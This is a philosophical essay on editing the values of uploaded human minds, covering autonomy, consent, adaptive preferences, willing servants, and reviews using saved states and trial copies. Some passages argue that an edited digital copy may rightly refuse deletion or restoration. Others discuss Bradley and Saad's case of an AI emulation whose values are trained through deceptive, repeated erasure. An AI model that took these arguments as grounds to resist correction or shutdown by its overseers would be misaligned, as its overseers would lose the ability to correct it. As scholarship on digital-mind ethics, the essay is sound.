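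According to Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling*, several authors accept that autonomy depends on the absence of certain kinds of manipulation in a person's past as well as on her current state of mind. Suppose ten years of good treatment make one uploaded copy of Ana loyal, and an engineer writes an identical file in an afternoon, false memories included. On this historical view, only one of the two is autonomous, and examining the files couldn't show which. Telling them apart would require the firm's records of how each file was made.

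A defender of Frankfurt can reply that nobody chooses the sources of her values. Parents and teachers shape a child's values before she can object, so if outside influence made values inauthentic, nobody would have authentic ones. The strength of this reply depends largely on why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, sets out two explanations. Philosophers who think that freedom is incompatible with determinism say that a manipulated person lacks ultimate control over what she does. Many of their opponents say that manipulation damages her psychological capacities, such as her ability to reflect and to govern her own will.

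The first explanation casts doubt on everyone's freedom, since the unedited Ana may not have ultimate control either. The second fits a crude edit well, because a woman who can no longer think critically about the firm has lost an ability. It fits a careful edit less well, if that edit leaves all her abilities intact and changes only what she cares about. If the careful edit is also objectionable, it must be for some reason other than damage.

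John Christman's test for autonomy is meant to take into account how a person came to have a desire, without requiring people to create their own values. As Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* describes it, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Ordinary upbringing can pass this test, since many adults don't mind how they came to love music when they look back on it.

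The result for edit C depends on when Ana reflects. If she watched the loyalty take shape while she still had her old values, she would resist it, and it would fail the test. If she studies the records a week later, she may have no objection. Christman's condition about inhibited reflection excludes an Ana who can't bear to examine her loyalty, but it doesn't clearly exclude one who examines it thoroughly and always reaches the same answer. In a later version of the theory, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from a trait after reflecting on how she came to have it. A loyal Ana might say that the firm rescued her from a lonely and selfish life, and not feel alienated. The firm could also select for this result by trying 500 edits and keeping the one whose recipient reflects on its history and accepts it.

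Philosophers who think responsibility depends on an agent's history disagree about how much history it requires. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, asks whether a responsible agent must have a past of a certain kind or need only lack a past of the wrong kind. The test cases are imaginary agents who have just come into existence and have never done anything. The duplicate whom the firm edits before she first runs is a puzzling variation on these cases. As a separate person, she has only ever held the loyal values, so the firm can say that it overrode no one's values. But it made her by altering a record of someone who had other values, and she remembers holding them.

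### Whether prior consent repairs the history

Beth never agreed to her new values, whereas Ana might agree to hers. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which preferences they have. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it prevents a person from correctly understanding why she wants what she wants. He accepts changes that come from learning or from deliberately planning one's own character.

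If Ana chose Edit A, it fits that account well. She knows why the craving is gone, and the change carries out a plan she made for herself. Her history then differs from Beth's in the way that seemed to matter, even though an engineer altered her brain model directly.

With edit C, her signature helps less. The firm planned her new character, and if she signed to keep running, she was planning for her survival. She would at least remember the edit and could explain her loyalty correctly. After edit B she could not correctly explain her good spirits, because she would have forgotten the death and presumably why she agreed to forget it. She might credit the weather. Her consent can make the deletion something she did to herself, but it can't give her the understanding that Colburn asks for.

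The signature must also cover the specific edit the firm makes. If Ana agrees to "whichever change I will later be happy with", she has authorized the search through 500 candidates without knowing what it will find. The firm could choose any of the five that would leave her happy, and she might have refused all five on Monday.

Even if Ana's prior consent makes the loyalty her own, her praise on Saturday is still a predictable result of the edit. It is no new evidence that the edit was good, just as falling asleep after deliberately taking a sleeping pill is no new evidence that a man was tired.

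### Emma

Consent can make up for a flawed process only if it comes from outside that process. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a case where it can't. A company called OpenMind builds a brain emulation named Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't an uploaded person in the usual sense, because she isn't a continuation of any one volunteer, but her mind ends up much like a human adult's.

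OpenMind wants Emma to be useful and safe. It tests her in simulated situations, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Eventually the engineers find a learning history that makes her hold the intended values deeply, in a way that feels authentic to her. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values. Then they copy her for sale. If anyone asked, she would say how happy she was to be filing tax returns. Every method the firm might use on Ana helps produce Emma's approval, including selection, since the engineers discard each version of Emma that answers wrongly.

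OpenMind might try to justify all this by getting Emma's consent. Bradley and Saad reply that the company faces a "start-up problem", because the process that produces her consent has to begin before she can give it. They also argue that she can't give informed consent while the company systematically deceives her about where she is and what is happening to her. Because the treatment is harmful and mainly benefits others, the evidence that she agrees would have to be unusually good. And since her psychology keeps changing, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she agrees at the next.

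OpenMind can't give Emma the right values from the beginning, as a defender might propose, because its engineers don't know how to write her values in advance. They can only shape them through training, so they keep producing Emmas who object, and changing or deleting them. Bradley and Saad discuss a different case, Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Garza. It comes into existence wanting above all to dive into the Sun for science, and it joyfully affirms this desire. Whether or not it is wrong to build such a craft, nobody has to override an earlier Sun Probe that wanted to live.

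Ana starts from a better position. If she lived as a biological human before her upload, she could have consented to her first edit then, when no engineer had ever been able to edit her values. That edit therefore needn't face the start-up problem, but her second might. Suppose the first makes her slightly more trusting of the firm, by design or by accident. Her agreement to the second then depends partly on that added trust, and the second may add more. After twenty edits, the firm can produce twenty sincere and properly signed consent forms, but Ana signed nineteen of them after the firm had already changed her.

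## Adaptive preferences and the contented edited person

Ana could come to favour the firm without any engineer editing her mind. Suppose no other company will run her for ten years, and she gradually stops wanting to leave. Philosophers would call this an adaptive preference, one shaped by limited options or bad conditions so that a person comes to want what she can get. They disagree about what is wrong with such preferences, and some of their answers apply poorly to someone whose contentment comes from an edit.

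### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), uses the fable against the utilitarian idea that an arrangement is just if it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster concludes that it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by pointing to his preferences.

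The economist Amartya Sen had a similar worry about measuring poverty by happiness. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's remark that a person who is hungry, ill and homeless can still count as happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

Natural adaptation usually has limits, since hunger still hurts however little a person hopes for. An editor could remove those limits. Suppose the firm can give Ana thirty hours of free time a week or none, and can edit her to be perfectly content with either. Her satisfaction would then give the firm no reason to choose thirty hours over none.

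Elster objected to only some changes of this kind. Colburn explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that Elster contrasted the fox with people who practise character planning, which means recognizing one's limits and deliberately shaping one's wants to fit them. A pianist who injures her hand might start to find concerts pretentious without noticing why, or she might accept that she will never perform again and set out to become interested in teaching. Elster thought that unconscious adaptation tends to lower a person's opinion of the options they have lost, and to go further than it needs to, while planning tends to raise their opinion of the options that remain.

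An edit that Ana chooses deliberately looks like character planning rather than adaptation. But Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing the two in Elster's work, and thinks that none succeeds. Elster called adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. If an engineer removes Ana's craving by changing her file, the process is causal even though Ana planned the change. Elster also said that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so do many harmless changes, such as getting sleepy in the evening.

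Elster's remaining suggestion was that in planning, a person shapes her desires to fit what she wants to desire. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her dislike of washing dishes, she has shaped one desire to suit another. Yet she may want to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women.

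Ana could be in the wife's position with edit C. If she wants to become loyal only because she sees no other way to keep running, the edit would carry out a plan, but the plan would be an adaptation to having one supplier. Edit A doesn't raise this worry unless she disowns the craving for a similar reason, for example if she stopped valuing a harmless pleasure because the firm penalizes it.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

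Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences are defective because they have covert explanations. An explanation is covert if it would stop being the right explanation once the person knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Members of the audience find they want ice cream and suppose they want it for its merits. If they learn about the advertisements, they may find better reasons for wanting it, or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he realizes that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

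Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he thinks people with covertly explained preferences haven't decided for themselves. He doesn't think autonomy requires knowing every cause of one's preferences. For example, a geneticist who could also have been a concert pianist may never have consciously compared the two careers, but she can still be autonomous if she could explain her choice if asked.

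Whether edit C fails this test depends on how the engineers build it. Suppose they give Ana a false belief that the firm once rescued her from deletion, and her loyalty rests on gratitude. The explanation is covert, because she would lose the gratitude if she read the records. Now suppose they install the devotion directly. She reads the records, learns that the firm gave her this attachment, says she is glad of it, and stays as devoted as before. Nothing had to be hidden from her, yet the firm controls her more securely than it did through the false belief. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is enough, and this version of edit C suggests that it isn't.

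Colburn mentions in a footnote that someone who has failed at open character planning might ask an expert to change his preferences covertly. Colburn still counts this as character planning, because the person made the decision openly. This describes edit B fairly well. Ana chooses the deletion knowingly, but the preferences she forms afterwards can depend on something she must not find out. She might save up for a house near the man whose death she has forgotten, and she would drop the plan if she learned why she so rarely thought of him.

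In a later chapter, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) argues that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. That seems right about the house, which would be worth little to Ana if she got it. It is harder to believe about parties. If Ana enjoys them again only because she no longer grieves, her enjoyment also depends on the deletion, but an evening with her friends still seems good for her.

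Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, looks instead at whether a person's preferences fit together afterwards. He thinks they do after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox may still like ripe grapes in general but not this bunch. A clumsy version of edit C might similarly leave Ana objecting to every employer who cut free time except her own. But the engineers could fix this by editing her general views about employers as well. Her preferences would then be coherent because the firm had changed more of her mind.

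### Is anything wrong with adapting?

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences. He regards many adaptive preferences as fully rational, and thinks that whether one is worth pursuing depends on how the person herself appraises it. This view is appealing in ordinary cases. If a runner with bad knees takes up swimming and is glad she did, it would be odd to call her enthusiasm suspect because she can no longer run.

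Bruckner's approach needs an account of what makes an appraisal proper, since people can endorse foolish things on reflection, and hardly anyone has full information about the alternatives. After edit B, Ana lacks a fact that matters a great deal to her appraisal. After edit C, she may have all the facts, but the firm has changed the values she uses to appraise them. The swimmer's knees limit what she can do, but they don't determine her opinion of swimming.

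Other philosophers look at the content of the preference. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, uses cases from gender and development work to argue that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. She concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people. Unlike the fox with the grapes, a girl who has never seen a school hasn't talked herself out of wanting to attend one, but she may still be missing something important.

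The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach is a theory of this kind. Nussbaum thinks justice depends on whether people can do certain centrally important things, not just on whether they are happy with their circumstances. On this view, a preference is defective if it conflicts with basic flourishing. If the loyal Ana is overworked, isolated and pleased about it, her pleasure doesn't excuse the overwork. A regulator could also check for overwork more easily, since working hours are easier to measure than the causes of an attitude.

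But suppose the firm treats her well. She has friends, leisure and secure running time, and lacks only an inclination to judge the firm for herself. Nussbaum and Khader could object only if independent judgement is itself part of basic flourishing. Many people would say it is, but a nun who has taken a vow of obedience might disagree, and it would be presumptuous to call her preferences defective for that reason alone. As Khader acknowledges, defining adaptive preferences by their history was appealing because it seemed to avoid taking sides in such disagreements.

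Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that adaptive preferences lack full autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. The swimmer's preference passes this test, because nobody wronged her by giving her bad knees. Edit C fails if the firm installed the loyalty without asking, or got Ana's agreement by threatening to cut off running time she had already paid for. It may pass if she had secure running time elsewhere and agreed anyway.

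The four accounts give different results even when Ana consented to every edit:

| What makes a preference defective | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colburn: a cause that must stay hidden | No defect | Later plans may be defective | No defect if her loyalty survives the truth |
| Bruckner: the person's own appraisal is unfavourable | No defect | No defect, unless her appraisal needs the missing fact | No defect, unless an edited appraisal doesn't count |
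| Nussbaum and Khader: conflict with basic flourishing | No defect | Depends on how much knowing of the death matters | Depends on her treatment and the value of independence |
| Enoch: injustice helped to cause it | No defect | No defect if nobody pressed her to forget | Depends on how the firm got her agreement |

Enoch's standard handles edit C best because it covers both what the firm did to Ana and the state it left her in. But applying it requires a prior view about which offers are unjust, and people will disagree about whether the offer is unjust if the firm lets her contract expire and then asks for loyalty in exchange for another decade.

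None of these accounts uses a simple check that works on many unedited people, which is to offer them the option they lacked and see whether they take it. If someone lowers the vine and the fox eats the grapes, he was never indifferent to them. If another supplier offers to run the Ana who has merely adapted, and she accepts, her earlier contentment reflected her lack of choice. The loyal Ana would refuse the offer however good it was. Her preference is more stable than the fox's, but the firm installed that stability too.

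### Contentment that outsiders misjudge

Discounting a contented person's testimony may be a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that people wrongly dismiss disabled people's contentment as mere adaptation. Begon writes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that growing evidence suggests disabled people report levels of welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Someone who already assumes that disability ruins a life could treat these reports as proof that disabled people have lowered their expectations.

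That response is circular. Anyone who gives it starts from the belief that the condition is bad, rejects the testimony of those who live with it for that reason, and then finds no evidence against the belief. Outsiders are also badly placed to judge the condition. When they imagine losing the use of their legs, they are likely to think about everything they could no longer do and forget how much of their life, including work, family, jokes and meals, would carry on much as before.

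Equal ratings shift the burden of proof to the critic who wants to set a person's contentment aside. The critic needs some evidence of distortion besides the fact that the person is content with something the critic would hate. Equal ratings still don't prove that nothing was lost, because people may change how they use a rating scale, as the volunteers who took edit C might.

For edit C, the firm's engineering records could provide that evidence. An injury changes what someone can do, and she then judges her new life by largely the same values as before. Nobody designed the injury so that she would approve of it. Disabled people also complain readily about inaccessible buildings, low incomes and other people's pity, so their contentment doesn't come from a general inability to find fault. If the loyal Ana can't find fault with the firm even when it mistreats her, her praise deserves much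 less weight than their reports of contentment.

Ana's friends should still be careful, because their embarrassment at her devotion may lead them to exaggerate how bad her days are. If she tells them that her work is interesting and that she sleeps better than she used to, they have little reason to doubt her just because her loyalty was edited.

### The willing servant

If the loyal Ana really is happy and her work harms nobody, a defender of edit C could say that a satisfied person has no complaint and that nobody else is entitled to make one for her. Philosophers have mostly discussed this argument for artificial minds built to enjoy serving.

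In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) attribute to the philosopher Steve Petersen the argument that there is nothing wrong with creating servants who enjoy serving, provided that their desires are coherent and strong enough to survive good reflection. Such a servant would be like a cheerful employee who likes washing dishes. The argument is meant to satisfy people who care about happiness, since the servants are happy, and people who care about autonomy, since the servants would choose service on reflection.

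Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with a scene in a futuristic restaurant, where an intelligent cow invites the diners to eat it. The cow looks forward to killing itself for their dinner and is hurt when one of them orders a salad. They object that the cow lacks self-respect, because it has the same moral standing as the diners yet values its life below their brief enjoyment. Their objection does not depend on the happiness the cow might have had in a meadow, since parents have no duty to create the happiest possible children, and there may be no meadow for it to live in. They blame the cow's creators for giving it a fine mind but leaving it unable to see its own worth.

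They don't condemn all self-sacrifice, and they admire people who risk their lives for their children or comrades. They are unsure about Sun Probe, a spacecraft that gladly dives into the Sun, because its scientific mission might be worth dying for. They object much more confidently to Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile and who adopts whatever views his owner holds. If the owner irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, Jeeves must have the same circular preferences.

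This suggests that edit C could take two forms. It might make Ana care about the firm's work, such as designing vaccines, in which case she could criticize the firm when it did that work badly. Or it might make her want whatever the firm's directors want, so that her aims would change whenever they changed their minds. The second version is close to Robo-Jeeves, and Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection applies fully to it. They would still object to the first version if the firm gave Ana no real chance to reconsider her devotion to vaccines. They think anyone who creates a mind with a human capacity for reflection owes it time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

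Someone who thinks every wrong must harm somebody may remain unconvinced. The cow gets what it wants, and if the restaurant had designed it to want something else, a different cow might have existed instead. Schwitzgebel and Garza must say that the cow's lack of self-respect is bad even if the cow doesn't mind. This is plausible in the cow's case, but it relies on a judgement about how a being ought to value itself, much as Nussbaum relies on a judgement about flourishing.

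### Why Ana is not a new mind

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which predates their *Propositions*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider designing new minds that would reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so precisely that its consent is assured. Making a satisfied mind need not take many resources, and their example is a digital mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist.

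Shulman and Bostrom note that many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be dutiful, even though parents teach duty all the time. But they see two differences between the child and a digital mind. Parents have an obvious default, which is to leave the child's genes alone, whereas programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered one, and so grow up guilty or frustrated, whereas programmers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflict. Shulman and Bostrom don't claim to settle whether the practice is acceptable.

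Neither difference helps the firm with Ana. She has a default, the values she holds on Monday, and the firm could leave them alone. She also has thirty or forty years of friendships, habits and opinions that fit her old independence, so the new loyalty may conflict with them for a long time. The engineers could reduce the conflict by editing the friendships and opinions too, but then they would be taking more from her to make the first change comfortable.

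The larger difference is that a new mind had no earlier wishes for its creators to disregard. Critics of building willing servants have to explain how a being can have a complaint about the only character it has ever had. Ana, however, refused the firm's edit, so she has a complaint on Monday, and nothing she says on Saturday removes it. So even a successful defence of willing servants would not justify making them out of people who already exist.

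Unlike OpenMind's Emma, Ana can also consent beforehand, so she may be able to authorize a devotion that no creator could get permission to install in a being who doesn't yet exist. Even if the firm edits a duplicate of Ana before the duplicate first runs, it can't claim that there were no default values, since it could have left the duplicate with Ana's.

### Justifying the edit and respecting the person

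Suppose the firm made edit C without permission, and three years later Ana is thriving and wants nothing changed. Her contentment doesn't justify what the firm did, any more than the fox's indifference justifies keeping the grapes from him. But other people must still decide how to treat her current wishes, and she still has a say in her own life even though her values came from a wrong.

Enoch thinks any sensible view has to accept both that consent matters and that it can be suspect. He criticizes Mill for treating the women's agreement to Mormon polygamy as enough to rule out forcible intervention by the state, without asking what conditions had shaped their wills. Enoch thinks Mill mistook a hard question for an easy one, but he doesn't claim that the state should have intervened.

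He also distinguishes two senses of autonomy. A person has non-alienation when her own deep commitments determine what happens to her, and sovereignty when she has the final say. The loyal Ana's claim to non-alienation is open to doubt, because philosophers disagree about whether installed values can be her own. Her claim to sovereignty is stronger, since she is a competent adult deciding about her own mind. Enoch holds that when injustice has shaped a preference, it also affects the reasons against interfering with that preference. Even if those reasons are weaker, they still count, and the firm's wrong doesn't give a stranger the right to manage Ana's life.

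It helps to ask what an edited person's preference is being used to justify. If she refuses another edit, even one meant to restore her independence, she is asking people to leave her mind alone, and they need a strong argument to do otherwise. If she offers to work without pay, the firm should not accept, because it would be using the loyalty it installed to gain something further from her. A court could require the firm to pay her the ordinary wage into an account with a separate supplier of running time, without altering her mind or stopping her from working there. This would override one of her wishes, as minimum wage laws do. But if the court is wrong about her, she only ends up with savings she doesn't want.

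Because Ana consented to edit A, there is little need to separate the question of whether the edit was justified from the question of how to treat her present wishes. Her permission justified the edit, and her friends can treat her present wishes as they would anyone else's.

Edit B is more delicate because her present wishes may conflict with instructions she doesn't know she gave. Suppose she told a friend on Monday to keep the man's death from her, and now asks the friend why the man never answers her messages. The friend can't use her contentment to decide what to say, because it depends on his answer. Lying would treat her old instruction as settling every later question. He might tell her that she once asked him to keep something painful from her, and ask whether she still wants him to. That would disturb her peace of mind, but she could then decide for herself with at least some idea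 of what she was deciding.

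## Trial copies, saved states and the power to undo an edit

Ana's friend can ask her whether she wants to know what she has forgotten, but he can't ask the Ana who still remembered the death. If Ana's state had been saved on Monday, someone could restore it and ask her. That Ana would have her old memories and values, and she could learn how the edit had turned out, which she couldn't know when she signed.

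Bostrom and Shulman suggest a check of this kind in one line of their list of possible safeguards. Earlier saved states of a digital mind would evaluate later changes after seeing their effects, then approve or veto them. Their proposal does not include the independent keeper, written criteria, trial copy, time limits or reversal period described below.

### Putting edit C through a review

Suppose Ana is considering edit C, and her running time is guaranteed whatever she decides. On Monday she deposits a saved state with a keeper who has no connection to the firm. The keeper computes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and gives it to several people Ana trusts. They can check the file against the fingerprint before anyone runs the saved state.

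Next she writes down what would count as success and failure, because the edit may change her standards. Success might mean that she finds her work more interesting and still sees her two closest friends every week. It would be a failure if she hid a safety fault to protect the firm, or let the firm cut her free time from thirty hours a week to ten without complaining. She won't think of everything, so she also lets the reviewer object on other grounds, provided the reviewer explains them.

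The keeper then duplicates Ana. The duplicate runs unedited for an hour and confirms that she still agrees, and engineers then install the loyalty in her. This trial copy lives with the edit for ninety days. Patheos' *Simulated Ethics and Brainmodding* (2012) proposes testing changes to uploaded minds this way, with volunteers who split in two so that the unchanged version serves as a control. The two versions start out identical, as separate volunteers never could. But if the trial copy quarrels with a friend in the fifth week, a single pair isn't enough to tell whether the loyalty caused it.

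Ninety days may also be too short. Suppose edit C will eventually damage Ana's friendships, and the damage has the same chance of appearing each day until it does, with a 50% chance of appearing within a year. The chance that the trial would reveal it is only 1 − 0.5^(90/365), or about 16%. If the trial copy ran at ten times normal speed, she would live through 900 days in the same period, and the chance would rise to about 82%. But her friends couldn't keep up with her, so she would spend most of those days without them, and the trial would be a poor test of her friendships.

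Ana could go on living during the trial while the keeper wakes the saved state to do the review. That would create a third Ana, who would need a future of her own after a week of reading. It is simpler to pause Ana on Monday and have her do the review when she resumes. She loses ninety days with her friends, but she keeps the values she had on Monday. If she kept running, she would tend to drift from her original even without edits, as *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out of uploads in general. The keeper's file is then a backup in case someone tampers with Ana while she is paused.

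When she resumes, Ana reads the engineers' log, the trial copy's working hours and whatever messages the copy is willing to share. She writes down a provisional decision before she questions the copy. She might ask what the firm would have to do to make the copy leave. Suppose the copy says she loves the work, sleeps better than she used to and now thinks the rule about free time was silly. The record shows that the copy has given up twelve of her thirty hours without complaint and has seen her friends twice in a month. The copy hasn't met the criterion for failure but has missed one of the criteria for success. Ana could veto the edit, or extend the trial by a month if the copy says the long hours were due to a deadline.

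If Ana approves, the firm can edit her too. Her approval is prior consent to her own edit, based on far better information than she had on Monday. For a year afterwards, the keeper holds the saved state, and engineers must reverse the edit if the edited Ana asks.

The review produces two opinions, which can combine in four ways:

| Ana after the review | The trial copy while loyal | What this supports |
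|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Ana can give well-informed consent to the same edit |
| Approves | Disapproves | Ana should wait and find out why; the copy should be offered a reversal |
| Vetoes | Approves | The firm should leave Ana unedited, but may not change the copy against her will |
| Vetoes | Disapproves | The firm should abandon the edit and offer the copy a reversal |

Ana would probably veto edit C, and the copy would probably approve it. The copy's approval would add little, because the edit produced it, but a complaint from the copy would deserve close attention. The two are more likely to agree on edit A, because both dislike the craving. With edit B, the interview itself could do harm. Ana would want to know whether forgetting the death had made the copy careless about people she loves, but she could hardly ask without revealing that someone had died.

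### How the review can go wrong

Ana still hasn't lived with the loyalty. She can read that the copy finds her work absorbing, but she may be no better able to value this than a childless person reading a parent's diary. Patheos asks how confident people can be that they would recognize an altered self as better if it was. A reviewer who can't recognize improvement will veto some good edits as well as bad ones, so a veto is weaker evidence of a bad edit than it may seem.

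The firm could reduce this problem by making the trial loyalty fade after ninety days. The copy would agree to this at the start, and Ana could question her before and after it faded. In the second interview, the copy would have roughly Monday's values and remember being loyal. She might still misjudge the experience, as people do when an old infatuation embarrasses them, but she would know far more about it than Ana does.

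The copy might also talk Ana into approving. The copy has Ana's memories up to Monday, so she knows which arguments move Ana and what Ana is ashamed of, and the firm has had ninety days to coach her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest special interfaces or guardian AIs for people dealing with extremely persuasive systems. Here a written interview with an adviser present might be enough. If Ana changes her provisional decision afterwards, she should be able to point to the fact or argument that changed it. She should still be open to persuasion, because the copy may have a good reason that Ana hadn't thought of.

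A dishonest keeper is more dangerous than a persuasive copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start copies from that moment for each new job. A keeper could use the same method to find the hour when Ana trusted the firm most. Hourly saves over a year would give 8,760 states. If Ana would approve edit C in only 1% of them, the keeper could still choose from about 88 that would approve it. Ana should therefore specify in advance which saved state will do the review, by its date and fingerprint.

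The fingerprint can't reveal lies in the record or in what the reviewer sees around her. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, OpenMind discovers that she does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. A keeper could similarly wake Ana in a good mood and show her ninety days of events that never happened. To guard against this, two keepers could hold separate records, and Ana's friends could be able to contact her directly. Shulman imagines monitoring teams with members from rival groups, each with its own way to alert the outside world. The reviewer's advisers could likewise come from rival organizations. Inspectors would see much private material, but Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could report any crime it found and then discard its memories of the inspection.

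Repeated edits also make it unclear which saved state should have the veto. Suppose Ana has ten edits over twenty years and the keeper stores a state before each one. If the oldest state keeps its veto, a woman who knows nothing of the past twenty years can forbid changes to someone she might barely recognize. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve highly detailed specifications of values for a very long time. A permanent veto would preserve one person's values in this way. But if only the latest state has a veto, every edit after the first needs the approval of someone the firm has already changed, so the firm can gradually change Ana as much as it likes. A majority vote among the saved states wouldn't help either, because nine of the ten were stored after the first edit.

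The length of time between the two states should probably matter. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who is destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a backup made before she promised to give lectures in China. He thinks she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup was five months old, and perhaps not if it was five years old. An old state's authority over its successors may also weaken with time. Ana could let the latest state decide most questions and give the oldest a veto only over changes to a few things she named at the time, such as her independence. That veto could lapse after ten years unless she renewed it. Ten years is arbitrary, and an earlier edit might lead Ana not to renew the veto, so this compromise would slow drift but not prevent it.

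### What the trial copy is owed

The trial copy is a person, and Ana's decision about the edit doesn't settle what happens to the copy, who remembers Ana's childhood as her own. The neuroscience writer Cerullo, quoted in Inverse, thinks personal identity can branch into several copies, each with a continuous consciousness. If that is right, the copy has as good a claim as Ana to be the woman who existed on Sunday. Even if identity can't branch, the copy can be harmed, because she has a mind like Ana's and has lived ninety days of her own life.

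Bostrom and Shulman say that a digital mind's original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist must both consider its welfare. For the trial copy, this duty falls on both the firm and Ana, who signed for the duplication. They owe the copy at least secure running time and enough money to start an independent life. They should arrange this before the trial, when neither knows whether they will like the result.

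If the loyalty is permanent, the firm still has one devoted employee, the trial copy, after Ana vetoes the edit. It could therefore run trials it expected her to reject, just to employ the copies. A rule against firms employing trial copies of their own edits would remove that incentive, though a loyal copy would be upset to lose the job. This is another reason to use an edit that fades. If the copy then wants the loyalty back, she will have lived both with and without it when she asks.

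An edit that fails badly might leave the copy in constant distress or unable to say what she wants. Sandberg, quoted by Gizmodo, says emulations may have rights and yet "have existences not worth experiencing". He asks when to turn them off and whether to store them indefinitely instead. If the copy can't decide, storing her is better than deleting her, because engineers may later learn how to repair the damage. Storage needn't cost much. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman suggest it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on storing their states. But storing a copy who is well and wants to keep living would deprive her of the life she has.

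The firm may point out that the copy agreed to her own deletion before the trial. Shulman argues that large-scale experiments on emulations would be feasible only if experimenters could delete failed versions. Some emulations might willingly accept this. On a view of survival that emphasizes psychological similarity, deleting an emulation and replacing it with last night's copy might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg similarly describes "partial deaths" in which an emulation loses only its memories since its last backup.

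That may comfort the copy if she has little to lose. After an hour, she may not mind if Ana carries on in her place, but after ninety days she may have a new friend and a half-finished project, and nobody else will remember them. Philosophers also disagree about the theory behind this comfort. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies.

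If the copy refuses deletion, her earlier agreement shouldn't override her. That agreement would be a Ulysses contract with no later self to benefit from it, and she may have signed it expecting to be the Ana who was only paused. If she is still loyal at the end of the trial, her agreement then isn't a safe basis for deletion either, since she might give it so that the firm can have its servers back. Shulman describes groups of emulations whose members willingly die for the group, and employers would have strong economic reasons to favour such workers. Nobody should ask the loyal copy to consent to deletion until her loyalty has gone.

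These duties make each trial a large commitment. If each trial copy is entitled to fifty years of running time, testing 500 candidate edits would oblige the firm to provide 25,000 years. The firm would have to choose carefully which edits to test, and it would have much less reason to search for one that happened to please Ana.

Patheos also raises the possibility that the two versions would want to merge at the end of the experiment, if the change had greatly improved one of them. Merging would leave only one person to support, but it might amount to death for one or both of them. It would also be a new edit to both minds, so both would have to consent.

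### Restoring someone who objects

Suppose the firm makes edit C without asking Ana, and a regulator finds out six months later. The keeper has Ana's saved state and her signed request to be restored. The loyal Ana, who is fully lucid and has read the engineers' log, refuses to be restored.

Restoring her against her will would itself be an unauthorized edit, because engineers would be changing the loyalties of a competent adult who was telling them to stop. Replacing her with the saved file would also erase six months of her life. A general power to restore people would be dangerous too. Cold Takes warns that whoever sets up a virtual environment for digital people might build in software that resets them. An official who could restore anyone whose values had been tampered with would have an excuse to reset people whose opinions he disliked.

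The argument for restoring Ana is that it returns what the firm took from her. In many legal systems, the owner of a stolen painting can recover it from an innocent buyer, even if the buyer has grown fond of it. Ana had at least as strong a claim to her independence, and the loyal Ana objects only because the firm removed it. If her objection is enough to prevent restoration, the firm keeps what it gained by wronging her, and other firms will learn that an edit won't be undone if the victim likes the result.

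This is a strong argument for taking the benefit away from the firm, but a weaker one for changing the loyal Ana. She would lose some of the attachments she lives by, whereas a buyer who returns a painting still has her own mind. The loyal Ana is also the person the firm wronged, and changing her to remedy that wrong would harm her a second time.

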